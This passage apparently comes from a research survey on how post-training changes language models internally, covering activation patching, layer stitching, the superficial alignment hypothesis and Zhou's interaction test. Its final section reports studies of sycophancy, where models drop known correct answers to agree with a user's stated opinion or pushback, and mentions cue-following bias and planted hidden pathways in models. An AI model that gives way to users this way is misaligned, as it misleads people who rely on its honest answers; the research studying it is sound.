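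The results for the two Gemma 3 models are less clear. Their base versions put only 19% and 26% of their probability on "True" and "False" together, so the scores compare two answers that these models would seldom give. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the post-trained statement states carried at most 19% of the repair. But when the post-trained model received the base model's statement states at layer 11, its score fell from 3.42 to 0.09. The changed statement states were therefore necessary for the repair but far from sufficient, which patching in only one direction would not have shown. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the statement states carried up to 45% of the repair. At layer 16 of 48, 90% of the repair was in the instruction and question before the statement.

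In all four models, the states after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward. The architecture partly explains this, because the answer comes from the last position and the information has to get there by some layer. The patches also don't show whether the difference arose at these positions or came from the statement in lower layers. Replacing the statement's states at all layers up to a given depth would distinguish the two, but Laubrock didn't do this.

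### Judging whether a text was written by an AI

On another judgment, post-training made the answers worse. Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. He used students' chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, each matched with AI-written counterparts. The models are unlikely to have seen the chats and newspaper articles in training, because these were unpublished or unavailable in digital form. Privacy and copyright prevent him from sharing the three collections, so nobody else can rerun this part. He therefore added the statements about cities, which are public.

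The probes again did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Simple word counts separated the texts at least as well, so the information wasn't deep. But most of the models' answers were near or below chance. Given the same prompt, the final model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change across the six families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Gemma 3 12B, for example, fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries. The prompt's wording mattered a great deal, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings Laubrock tried.

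A negative d′ here means that the probability of "AI" relative to "human" tended to be higher for human texts than for AI texts. In 23 of the 36 conditions, though, the model's answers to human and AI texts differed little, because it gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship. But the AI messages had been prompted to sound like a private group chat, and they contained more verbs and fewer long words than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models apply an outdated stereotype of AI writing, though he can't test this directly. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt helped in most conditions, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

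Post-training also changed how the models combine a text with other information in the prompt. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-written. For an ideal observer, the difference should add

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The base models moved by 6% to 51% of this amount, and five of the six post-trained models by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much. Some of the increase is a matter of scale, because the post-trained models' log-odds also varied more from text to text.

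#### Early layers and odd hybrids

On the textbook summaries, SFT lowered Apertus's score from 0.43 to −0.04. When base and SFT layers were stitched together, the score depended mainly on the lower layers. A model with the first 8 layers from SFT and the other 24 from base lost the base model's discrimination (−0.50), while one with the first 8 from base and the other 24 from SFT kept it (0.59). If SFT had changed only the last steps before the output, the upper layers should have decided the score. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

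If the early layers simply carried the difference between the base model and the SFT model, the hybrid should score between them, but its score of −0.50 is far below both. Another hybrid, with only its first layer from the SFT model, scored 0.73, better than either model. Six of the 18 Apertus hybrids and four of the 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of their two parent models.

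As a control, Laubrock tested the same stitched checkpoints on the statements about varied facts, and only 1 of 28 hybrids was reliably outside. So stitching doesn't damage the models in general. But the models' answers were far from chance on those statements and close to chance on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. He didn't run a proper control, which would be a judgment near chance that SFT had left alone. On the chats, the first 8 SFT layers did not produce the effect of SFT in either model. I therefore trust the finding that early layers can disrupt this judgment more than the finding that SFT's own effect arises there.

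The patching results are clearer. From layer 14 onward, exchanging the states of the textbook summaries changed nothing in either model, while the states after the summaries accounted for most or all of the difference. Before layer 14, the summaries' states had no effect in OLMo 2. In Apertus, they accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12 when the base model received them.

The two models showed opposite patterns for negation and authorship. In OLMo 2, SFT strongly changed the representation of negated statements but had no measurable effect on authorship judgments through the representation of the texts. In Apertus, the representation of the text mattered more for authorship than that of the statement did for negation. Whether SFT changes a concept can therefore vary between judgments, even with the same model and training recipe, so an auditor can't check one judgment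 and assume the same for the next.

Probes, a less sensitive test, gave a similar result. A probe trained on the text positions of one checkpoint lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average when applied to the other, at any depth. At the last position, the average loss in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9. On the longer texts, the probes were often at their maximum, so the test could hardly fail. It could fail on the chats, but the largest loss at the text positions there was still only 0.16. However, the Apertus patches show that the text's states had changed in some way that affected the answer. Probes can miss such a change because each follows one direction and can transfer perfectly while other parts of the vector change.

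Laubrock also tried a third judgment, whether a hotel review is genuine, and all the models performed close to chance. The effects of post-training were small and differed in sign, and Laubrock could not locate them consistently with either stitching or patching.

### What sets the direction of the change

Laubrock searched the SFT data for a possible reason why post-training helped with negation and hurt with authorship. The OLMo 2 data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, and he estimates about 2,300 for Apertus. He found no requests in either dataset to judge whether a text is AI-written. This fits the idea that SFT improves a readout when the data contain valid examples of the judgment, but a pattern search of two datasets can't establish it.

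He therefore changed the training data himself. Using LoRA, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with 1,994 judgments of German news texts. In one version the labels were correct. In another he labelled the more formal texts "AI" regardless of who wrote them, and in a third the labels were random. In the last version he kept the texts but asked about their topic instead.

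| d′ of the answers on | No judgments added | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels made the answers nearly perfect on unseen news and much better on two other kinds of text with different AI authors. On the chats, accuracy fell below chance after the same training. Practice with yes-or-no questions doesn't explain these changes, since fine-tuning on the topic question had almost no effect.

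The likely reason is that the features that mark AI-written news mark human-written chats. Laubrock trained a probe on unseen news in the base model and applied it to the chats. The probe tended to score human-written chats as more AI-like than AI-written ones, with a d′ of −0.44. If fine-tuning on correct labels taught the model to read this signal, its answers to individual chats should follow the probe's scores, and they did, with a rank correlation of 0.68. For the models trained without judgments, on random labels or on the topic question, the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.04.

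Any classifier of AI-written news might agree with the fine-tuned model, whatever happens inside it. Two classifiers that count words and letter sequences agreed with it less than the probe did (0.32 and 0.43), and controlling for either one left the probe's correlation at about 0.6. The probes at the text positions also transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. These results are the study's best evidence that fine-tuning changed how the concept is read and not the concept itself, because the probe comes from the base model and can't have been affected by the fine-tuning. However, Laubrock already knew about the inversion on the chats when he designed the test.

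The experiment covers one base model and doesn't explain the decline after the developers' own SFT. Their checkpoint scored about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, while the version trained only on ordinary conversations scored close to the base model. That version used a LoRA and only 2% of the developers' conversations, so the decline could come from the rest of the data or from updating all the weights.

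### How superficial is post-training?

Laubrock regards his results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. That seems fair, because in the upper half of the network the states of a text or statement were largely interchangeable between checkpoints. Du and colleagues found much the same with probes. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the Llama 3.1 8B base model classified the instruction-tuned version's states with 95.9% accuracy, slightly better than a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version itself.

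When they patched states between the models, however, the base model's states almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the post-trained model's states often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. OLMo 2 is a partial exception, since its base model could use most of what SFT had changed in the statement.

"Superficial" implies a change of style close to the output, and this part of the hypothesis fits the evidence poorly. The repair of negation depended on layers 9 to 16 of 32, and it turned answers that were often wrong into correct ones. In OLMo 2, the repair also involved the representation of the statement itself.

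Some of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis's vague terms. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a measure of program length,

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given the model weights θ.

The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, so the formula puts three older arguments for the hypothesis on one scale: that a good prompt is enough, that a few examples are, or that a few parameters are.

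Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models exceeded 30%. The smaller OLMo 3 7B base model needed about five million bits to reach its best score, while the post-trained version gained little from any program longer than 10,000 bits. On this account, post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach existing abilities. The post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, which could explain part of the reduction.

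This measure doesn't show where in the network a change occurs or how much it affects the answers. In Laubrock's training study, training on fewer than two thousand labelled texts made a model nearly perfect on news and worse than chance on chats. That is a tiny amount of information by the standards of pretraining, but its effect is hard to call superficial.

Critics have used other definitions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that two groups took the hypothesis to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its best performance, and found that performance usually keeps rising with more fine-tuning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that successes with a few examples or a clever prompt show only that superficial methods work to some degree. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining only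 its final linear projection onto words. By this standard, reasoning tasks need more than superficial knowledge.

The repair of negation is an awkward case for that definition. SFT made the repair in the middle layers, but the truth was already linearly decodable at the last position of the base model. Retraining the final projection might therefore have repaired the answers too, if the information survives to the last layer. An auditor needs to know what training actually changes, which may not be the smallest change that would be sufficient.

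### Does fine-tuning strengthen what is already there?

A related view is that fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms built during pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this by telling models which of seven labelled boxes held each of seven objects, then asking what one box contained. The base model, Llama-7B, answered correctly 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although the task involves no arithmetic. A third, Vicuna-7B, was fine-tuned on conversations and scored 67%.

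The researchers traced the base model's answer to 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group, at the first mention of the box's label, collects information about that part of the text. The second group, at the label in the question, works out the position of the correct object. The third group brings this position to the end of the prompt, and the last group uses it to attend to the object and copy it.

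They then replaced the outputs of all heads except these 72 with averages and left the feed-forward blocks in place. The base model still scored 66%. With the same 72 heads, Vicuna scored 65% and the arithmetic models scored 72% to 73%. Explaining the rest of the arithmetic models' performance required circuits of about 175 heads. These included roughly the original 72, and the additional heads had the same functions.

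To find the step that had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of each group of heads from the arithmetic models into the base model. Copying the outputs of the heads that copy the object raised the base model's performance to the arithmetic models' full level. This doesn't show that their step had improved, because their output contains the answer and so would transfer an improvement from any earlier step. The heads that pass on the object's position also raised performance substantially, although they don't carry the object itself, so fine-tuning had improved at least one step before the final one.

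This view is harder to apply to the Apertus base model, which ranked negated statements the wrong way round. Strengthening the mechanism behind those answers would have made them worse. The view could still hold if the model had two mechanisms, one that ignores the negation and one that takes it into account, and SFT gave the second more influence over the answer. The perfect probe scores are compatible with that, but nobody has traced the two mechanisms. Prakash and colleagues chose a task on which the base model was already fairly good, and they say that one task and three fine-tuned models can't show how typical their result is.

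*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) supports the strengthening view for an unwanted behaviour, following cues in a multiple-choice prompt such as a suggested answer. The attention heads responsible exist after pretraining, and a small amount of general assistant training activates them in chat format. In two public training pipelines, the final stage of reinforcement learning then strengthens the effect of cues. When the researchers swapped attention in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage, each checkpoint moved most of the way to the other's response to suggested answers. They tested only one pair of models per pipeline, on few items. The paper claims only that post-training doesn't build this circuit, and says it may change the heads in other ways.

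What fine-tuning teaches also seems to affect whether it works by rewriting a few states or by changing later computation. Besides bad medical advice, Loos and Eberle tested 11 other kinds of fine-tuning by giving the base model the fine-tuned model's stored states. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred, and dispositions such as sycophancy transferred to a considerable degree. Skills such as extracting structured records from text mostly did not transfer, so they depend on the fine-tuned weights while the model writes.

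A behaviour that transfers through the stored states can still be a changed readout in Laubrock's sense, because the stored states include the positions after the user's text, where much of the effect was. For habits and dispositions, the pivotal positions were mostly in the system prompt and in the template tokens just before the answer, and adding the user's own words usually made little difference. Laubrock's prompts had no chat template, and on the chats most of the difference was at the cue "Antwort:" ("Answer:") and the last position. The two results probably have in common the place where the model prepares its answer, whichever tokens mark it. With full fine-tuning or higher learning rates, Loos and Eberle's models relied less on the stored states, so their LoRA results may overstate how often a few positions hold the behaviour.

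## When a change in later layers depends on earlier ones

A fine-tuned model's late layers can be necessary for a behaviour but unable to produce it alone. If replacing them with the base model's late layers removes the behaviour, the fine-tuned late layers might contain the whole change, or they might only work on a state that the fine-tuned earlier layers prepare. Zhou (2026) distinguishes these cases with an interaction test in *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout*.

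### The four-cell test

Zhou gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt and lets both continue it, always with the likeliest next token, until they disagree. When asked what causes the seasons, for example, the two OLMo 2 models agree on three tokens, and then the base model prefers "axis" and the fine-tuned one "tilt". At that point Zhou measures the margin

Y = score of the fine-tuned model's word − score of the base model's word.

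Zhou then stitches the two models at about 60% of their depth. The residual streams at the cut are the earlier-layer state, and pairing either model's state with either model's late layers gives four forward passes: the two original models and two hybrids. In Y(state, late layers), let B stand for the base model and F for the fine-tuned one. Replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones then has two effects, depending on the state they receive:

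late effect on the base state = Y(B, F) − Y(B, B)

late effect on the fine-tuned state = Y(F, F) − Y(F, B)

C = [Y(F, F) − Y(F, B)] − [Y(B, F) − Y(B, B)].

C is Zhou's interaction, the late effect on the fine-tuned state minus the late effect on the base state.

Zhou ran this on five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the fine-tuned late layers added 0.759 logits on the base state and 2.439 on the fine-tuned state, so

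C = 2.439 − 0.759 = +1.680.

C was positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.25 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 in Mistral 7B. An extra 1.68 logits multiplies the odds of the fine-tuned model's word over the base model's word by about 5.4.

The paper also gives the total difference in Y between the original models, 4.991 logits, from which one can work out the remaining cell. With the base model's own margin set to zero, the averages are:

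| | Base late layers | Fine-tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base state | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned state | 2.55 | 4.99 |

The fine-tuned state alone accounts for 2.55 logits, the late layers alone for 0.76, and 1.68 require both. The largest share comes from the earlier layers, and the base model's late layers can turn the fine-tuned state into a preference for the new word. C is 1.68 whether we subtract along the rows or the columns, so it shows that the two changes depend on each other but not which one adapted to the other.

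Such a dependence could arise from a single late neuron. Suppose fine-tuning adds a neuron that contributes 3 · max(0, x − 1) to Y, where x is a number in the incoming state. If x is 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model, the neuron adds 3 logits when given the fine-tuned state and nothing when given the base state, so C is 3. If x was already 2 in the base model, the neuron adds 3 logits for both states, so C is 0. Someone who studied only the fine-tuned model would measure a late effect of 3 logits in both cases.

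The late effect in the fine-tuned model is the sum of the late effect on the base state and C. One measurement of the sum can't separate the two, so we can't tell from the size of a late effect how much it depends on the earlier changes.

### Seven descendants of one base model

OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics, has a larger late effect than the instruction-tuned average, but that effect shows no dependence on the earlier layers. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits when given the base model's state and 3.275 when given OpenMath2's own state. C was −0.154, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to 0.13. The prompts don't explain the lack of dependence, because the instruction-tuned descendants of Llama had an average C of +1.67 on the same kind of prompt.

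Zhou compared seven descendants of this base model in all. Five of them are released models, with these results on prompts about instructions and formatting:

| Model | Late effect on base state | Late effect on own state | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 1.02 | 2.07 | 1.05 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 1.07 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
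| Tülu 3, final | 1.04 | 2.41 | 1.37 |
| OpenMath2 | 1.41 | 1.05 | −0.36 |

OpenMath2 and the Tülu SFT model have similar late effects on their own states, but only the Tülu SFT model's effect depends partly on its own earlier layers. C is more than four times as large in the final Tülu model as in the SFT model.

A negative C, such as OpenMath2's, means that the fine-tuned late layers raise Y less on the fine-tuned state than on the base state. This happens if either half of the network, once fine-tuned, can produce much of the increase in Y alone. If the fine-tuned state alone raises Y by 5, the fine-tuned late layers alone raise it by 5, and both together raise it by 6, then the late layers add only 1 on the fine-tuned state, and C is 1 − 5 = −4.

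Zhou trained the other two descendants with LoRA, one on program code and one on biomedical text. On the main prompts, C was −0.002 for the code model and 0.018 for the biomedical model. These values are less informative than OpenMath2's because the training lowered prediction error in each domain by less than 5%, and a model that barely differs from its original will have a small C in any case. On biomedical prompts, where the biomedical model had learned something relevant, its C was 0.28.

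Preference training seems to add much of the dependence. When Zhou held the prompts and the pair of words fixed, the SFT version of OLMo 2 had 40% of the final model's C, and the version after preference training had 85%. The figures for Tülu were 29% and 84%. In Laubrock's tests, SFT alone repaired OLMo 2's answers to negated statements, so a small share of the final C doesn't mean a training stage had little effect.

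Zhou's explanation is that the base model's earlier layers already carry most of what OpenMath2 needs, and that training mainly improved how the late layers use it. Following instructions may instead require the earlier layers to identify which task, format or tone a prompt calls for. This explanation is plausible, but the seven models also differ in their training data, how long they were trained and the words they were trained to produce.

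### Where a behaviour shows and where it comes from

Claims that a behaviour is located in the late layers usually rest on measurements inside the fine-tuned model, which can be misleading. In Zhou's data, the late feed-forward blocks of the instruction-tuned models contributed 0.99 logits toward the fine-tuned model's word, compared with 0.14 from the middle blocks and −0.09 from the early ones. But adding the late feed-forward updates to the base model raised the margin by only 0.004.

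The effect of the late layers can change sign depending on the state they receive. On a set of prompts with more factual and reasoning questions, the fine-tuned late layers lowered the fine-tuned model's word by 1.18 logits when they received the base model's state. C was +1.81, so they raised the word by about 0.63 logits when they received the fine-tuned model's state.

The measurements inside the fine-tuned model correctly describe where a preference appears, but they don't show that its late layers would produce the same preference from the base model's state. Training an adapter only in the late layers doesn't show this either, because that adapter learns to work with the base state from the start.

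*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), a companion paper, found that instruction-tuned models settle on their next word later in the network than base models do. It measures the KL divergence between a lens reading at each layer and the model's own final output. Moving the fine-tuned model's late feed-forward blocks into the base model increased this divergence by 0.34 nats in the last fifth of the layers, whereas moving early or middle blocks hardly changed it. Moving the base model's late blocks into the fine-tuned model reduced it by 0.51 nats, and random changes of matched size had almost no effect.

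The paper says that, of the interventions tested, changing the late blocks affects the delay most, but it explicitly does not call those blocks a self-contained module. Subtracting the two numbers gives a rough C for this measure of 0.51 − 0.34 = 0.17 nats, so about two thirds of the late effect carries over to the base model. But in a separate audit of the late window, the effect was 0.63 in the fine-tuned model and only 0.07 in the base model, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On those figures, nearly all of the late effect depends on the rest of the fine-tuned model.

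The same question applies to claims about middle layers. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied the states of the tuned Llama 3.2 1B into the base model one layer at a time and measured how much more the base model then favoured the answers people preferred in 80 pairs. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, especially layer 8, and the paper concludes that early and late layers are largely unaffected.

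Copying a layer's states corresponds to one hybrid, Y(F, B). It shows that the base model's upper layers can use the tuned state (the 2.55 in Zhou's averages). It can't show that the layers below did little, because the copied state includes all their effects. It also never runs the tuned upper layers. Chaudhury also fitted a regression that predicts the gain from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference there went with a smaller gain. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that exchanging activations between models identifies where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where the change originates.

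A model can store a state in just one or two directions and still use several components to read it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a sequence of moves, in two versions of the task with slightly different rules. In both versions, changing one or two directions at a single token made the model continue from a different state. In one version, disabling a single attention connection removed 94% of this effect. In the other, no component accounted for more than 24% of it, and a group of four connections accounted for 69%.

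Zhou looked for the parts of the late layers that depend on the earlier state, using features learned jointly from both models' last few feed-forward blocks. In the three model families where the features were accurate enough, 200 of them accounted for 26% to 48% of the interaction in those final layers. These features mattered more when the fine-tuned late layers received the fine-tuned state than when they received the base state, as the neuron in the example above does. But copying their activations into the hybrid with the base state raised Y by only 0.49 logits, about 8% of what that hybrid lacked.

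### The cut, the coordinates and the choice of word

C depends on where the network is cut. If the cut is above the last layer, there are no late layers to exchange, so C is zero. If it is below the first layer, C is close to zero because both models start from nearly the same word vectors. Zhou fixed the cut at about 60% of depth before combining results from the five pairs. In the four smaller pairs, exchanging only the last three layers retained 52% of the interaction, and exchanging only the last layer retained 23%. The dependence is therefore spread over many late layers, and a value of C is hard to interpret without knowing the depth of the cut.

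The two models might also represent the same information in different coordinates. If fine-tuning rotated the residual stream at the cut and adjusted the late layers to match, the hybrids would fail only because their early and late layers used different coordinates. If the hybrids then favoured neither word, both their margins would be zero and C would be Y(F, F) + Y(B, B). Since Y(B, B) is negative, C would be positive whenever the fine-tuned model prefers its word more strongly than the base model prefers its own, which is quite likely if fine-tuning makes a model more confident.

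A Procrustes alignment can test whether the interaction comes only from rotated coordinates. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's states onto the other's and applies it before the hybrid pass. If rotation were the only cause, the interaction would disappear. OpenMath2's late layers work as well with the base model's state as with the fine-tuned model's. This suggests, indirectly, that fine-tuning doesn't have to make the coordinates incompatible, though it might still do so in the instruction-tuned models.

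Zhou measures Y where the two models disagree, on the two words they disagree about, and this selection makes the original models' margins extreme. It doesn't obviously inflate C, because it raises Y(F, F) and lowers Y(B, B), and C contains their sum. But it does affect how representative C is. C was 56% as large at random later disagreements in the same texts as at the first disagreement. It was close to zero when measured before the models diverged, on the words they would later disagree about. When Zhou let one model write the text alone and then looked for disagreements, C was about 1.5 logits whichever model had written it.

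### What hybrid passes cannot show

A hybrid network has not itself been trained. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push internal states outside their natural range, and proves that exhaustive patching must do so in a simple geometric setting. In Zhou's hybrids, the late layers receive a state that occurs naturally in the other model but that they had never received in their final form.

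Two of Zhou's controls address this. When the state moved gradually from the base model's to the fine-tuned model's, the late effect grew smoothly, with no sign of a sudden breakdown. Scrambled changes of the same size produced 0.31 times the interaction of the real change, which suggests that some of the 1.68 logits could come from disturbance in general.

A state that looks natural can also produce the right answer by an unnatural route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could become active when an intervention altered the state. Liu and Chen then tried to use the distance between the altered state and its natural neighbours to identify which interventions had succeeded through a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, this method did worse than guessing in all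 four models.

It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one optimised intervention on subject–verb agreement. Zhou's patches should be less likely to rely on such activity because they aren't optimised to produce an answer, but checking that a hybrid state looks normal wouldn't rule it out.

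Such interactions are also common within a single model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed that ordinary activation patching often mixes a component's own effect with an interaction between two parts, the component and everything that bypasses it. This interaction term has the same algebraic form as C. They proved that it is zero if the effects of the two parts simply add, and that the upper limit on its size grows with how far each part has moved. In GPT-2 medium, rankings of attention heads with and without the term had a correlation of only 0.15.

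Their proof concerns changed activations, while Zhou also exchanges the late layers' weights, so the limit doesn't apply directly. But similar reasoning suggests that more training could raise C by changing both halves more, so the increase from 0.29 to 1.37 between the Tülu SFT and final models doesn't necessarily mean that the later stages taught a special kind of coordination.

Finally, the test covers one word at a time, on raw text without the chat template that instruction-tuned models normally receive. The template can make a large difference. In the convergence-gap study, the fine-tuned models' delay relative to the base models was 1.18 nats with the template and 0.55 without it, on the same text. A single word can also affect whether the final answer is correct. On reasoning problems, Zhou made the fine-tuned model continue from either its own preferred word or the base model's,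 and the share of correct answers was 15.7 percentage points higher with its own. That experiment used no hybrids, so it doesn't show that the interaction between layers affects the answers.

### Related tests by other researchers

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether the effect of one attention head depends on an earlier head. Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5. Patching one place at a time generally can't show whether the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed, because the experiment never changes both. The researchers added runs that changed both heads in a well-known GPT-2 small circuit for choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

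The effect carries over almost completely in this case, which is a reason not to assume interactions everywhere. But the experiment held the later head's output fixed, which blocks the main way the earlier head influences it. Zhou's late layers recompute everything from the state they receive, so C includes that influence and the two results are compatible.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) is the closest later test of fine-tuning by another author. Dalton crossed the SFT and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on addition problems and copied in states from a problem with the opposite carry (the 1 that moves to the next column). At layer 27 of 32, the interaction for the next digit was −0.025 nats, with an interval that includes zero. The result at layer 28 was similar.

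This is weak evidence against Zhou's finding. The natural examples came from only 15 pairs of problems, and in a controlled test with 64 other pairs, copying the states never produced the answer that the changed carry implied. If the states hardly control the answer, the two checkpoints have little to process differently. Dalton also compared two post-trained checkpoints, whereas Zhou's main result compares a base model with a post-trained one.

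In another of Dalton's experiments, the SFT model and the final model each wrote out reasoning for 100 additions, then completed the answers from their own reasoning and from each other's. Switching from the SFT model's reasoning to the final model's raised accuracy from 89% to 96% when the SFT model answered and from 91% to 95% when the final model did. The interaction, meaning the final model's gain minus the SFT model's, was −3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 1. Most of the benefit of the later training was in the written reasoning, which the SFT model could use about as well as the final model.

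## Honesty: how a known answer gives way to a false one

A language model may give a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the right one. It may also have learned the right answer but give another because of something in the prompt or in its training. Or training may have changed what the model treats as true. The output can be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the layers that produce it. Researchers have traced the second case most closely in sycophantic agreement, where a model drops a correct answer because the user has stated a different one.

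### From the user's opinion to the model's answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering, each in three forms. The plain prompt contains only the question and its four choices, and the model answers correctly. In one example, the correct answer is D, helium. The deceptive prompt adds a wrong opinion, "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen, and the model switches to B. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of helium and hydrogen, so the model answers B, which is now correct.

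The deceptive and label-swapped prompts lead to the same letter for different reasons, so a component that matters only in the deceptive run must be processing the user's opinion and not just producing a new letter. To make sure that the model knew the answers, Chen and colleagues selected questions that it answered correctly both in their original form and after every swap of letters or choice texts. Of these, they kept the 32.8% that the model got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong choice.

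The first test applied the logit lens at the last position, comparing only the four answer letters. Through layer 16 (of 32, numbered from 0), each letter's probability stayed close to 25%. From layer 17 onward, the probability rose sharply for the correct letter in the plain run and for the user's letter in the deceptive run. Taken alone, these results suggest that the user's opinion takes effect at layer 17.

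Patching pointed to an earlier layer than the lens did. Chen and colleagues copied the last position's vector from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's preference returned to its original answer. In the label-swapped run, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, then abruptly began to restore the original preference. In the deceptive run, it began to do so at about layer 12. Copying before that layer has little effect because later layers can still fetch the opinion from its own position in the prompt. By layer 12, the last position already holds information about the opinion that affects the answer, in a form that the lens can't read. Chen and colleagues call this earlier step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval.

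#### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

Only attention can bring the opinion to the last position, so the researchers then patched the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads separately. From layer 17 onward, mostly the same heads (the answer-retrieval heads) mattered in the deceptive and label-swapped runs, with a correlation of 0.85 between their effects. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads (the opinion heads) had a strong effect only when the prompt contained an opinion.

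Probes on the heads' outputs support the distinction. In the deceptive run, probes on the opinion heads identified the user's answer well but the correct answer poorly. Probes on the answer-retrieval heads identified whichever answer the model was about to give.

An opinion head seems to carry a pointer to the user's answer more than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues tested this by taking a head's output from one trivia question, where the user had stated a wrong answer, and inserting it into an unrelated question. The output of an answer-retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely. The output of an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect, as one would expect if it meant something like "the answer the user named", since the user named a different answer in the second prompt.

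Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions. Setting a head's output to zero is cruder, because it also removes whatever else the head does. Even so, zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy under the deceptive prompt by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy under the plain prompt by at most 6 points.

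Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B showed the same order of steps, but their opinion signal was spread over more heads. Patching ten heads left 18.6% of the answers sycophantic in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma, and zeroing one head gained at most 16 to 18 points. Removing sycophancy by editing a few components is therefore most promising in Llama.

#### Other ways of putting pressure on a model

In Llama, mostly the same early heads carried the user's opinion when the question had no lettered choices, when the user disagreed only after the model had answered, and when the user described the answer without using any of its words (hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element"). In each case, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the original test, so they can't simply be copying a letter or a word.

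Pushback such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" works differently. It names no alternative answer, so the model has no opinion to look up. Only four of the top ten early heads were the same, and the correlation with the original effects fell to 0.27. Several heads that contributed only under this kind of pushback carried the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, which allows the model to choose another. This is plausible, but they didn't trace how the suppression works. Since the two mechanisms overlap so little, disabling the opinion heads might not do much to stop the model from giving way when a user merely expresses doubt.

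### Why the override can look late

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, placed the override in the late layers of the same Llama model. Using the logit lens, they found that the model's preferences in runs with and without an opinion diverged at layers 16 to 19. Patching the last layer with the state from a run without an opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%.

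This is compatible with the opinion arriving at layer 12. The lens readings show at which layer the model retrieves the answer, and the two studies roughly agree about that. The patch can't show where the opinion arrives, because an exchange at the last layer would have worked equally well whether the opinion had arrived at layer 12 or layer 30.

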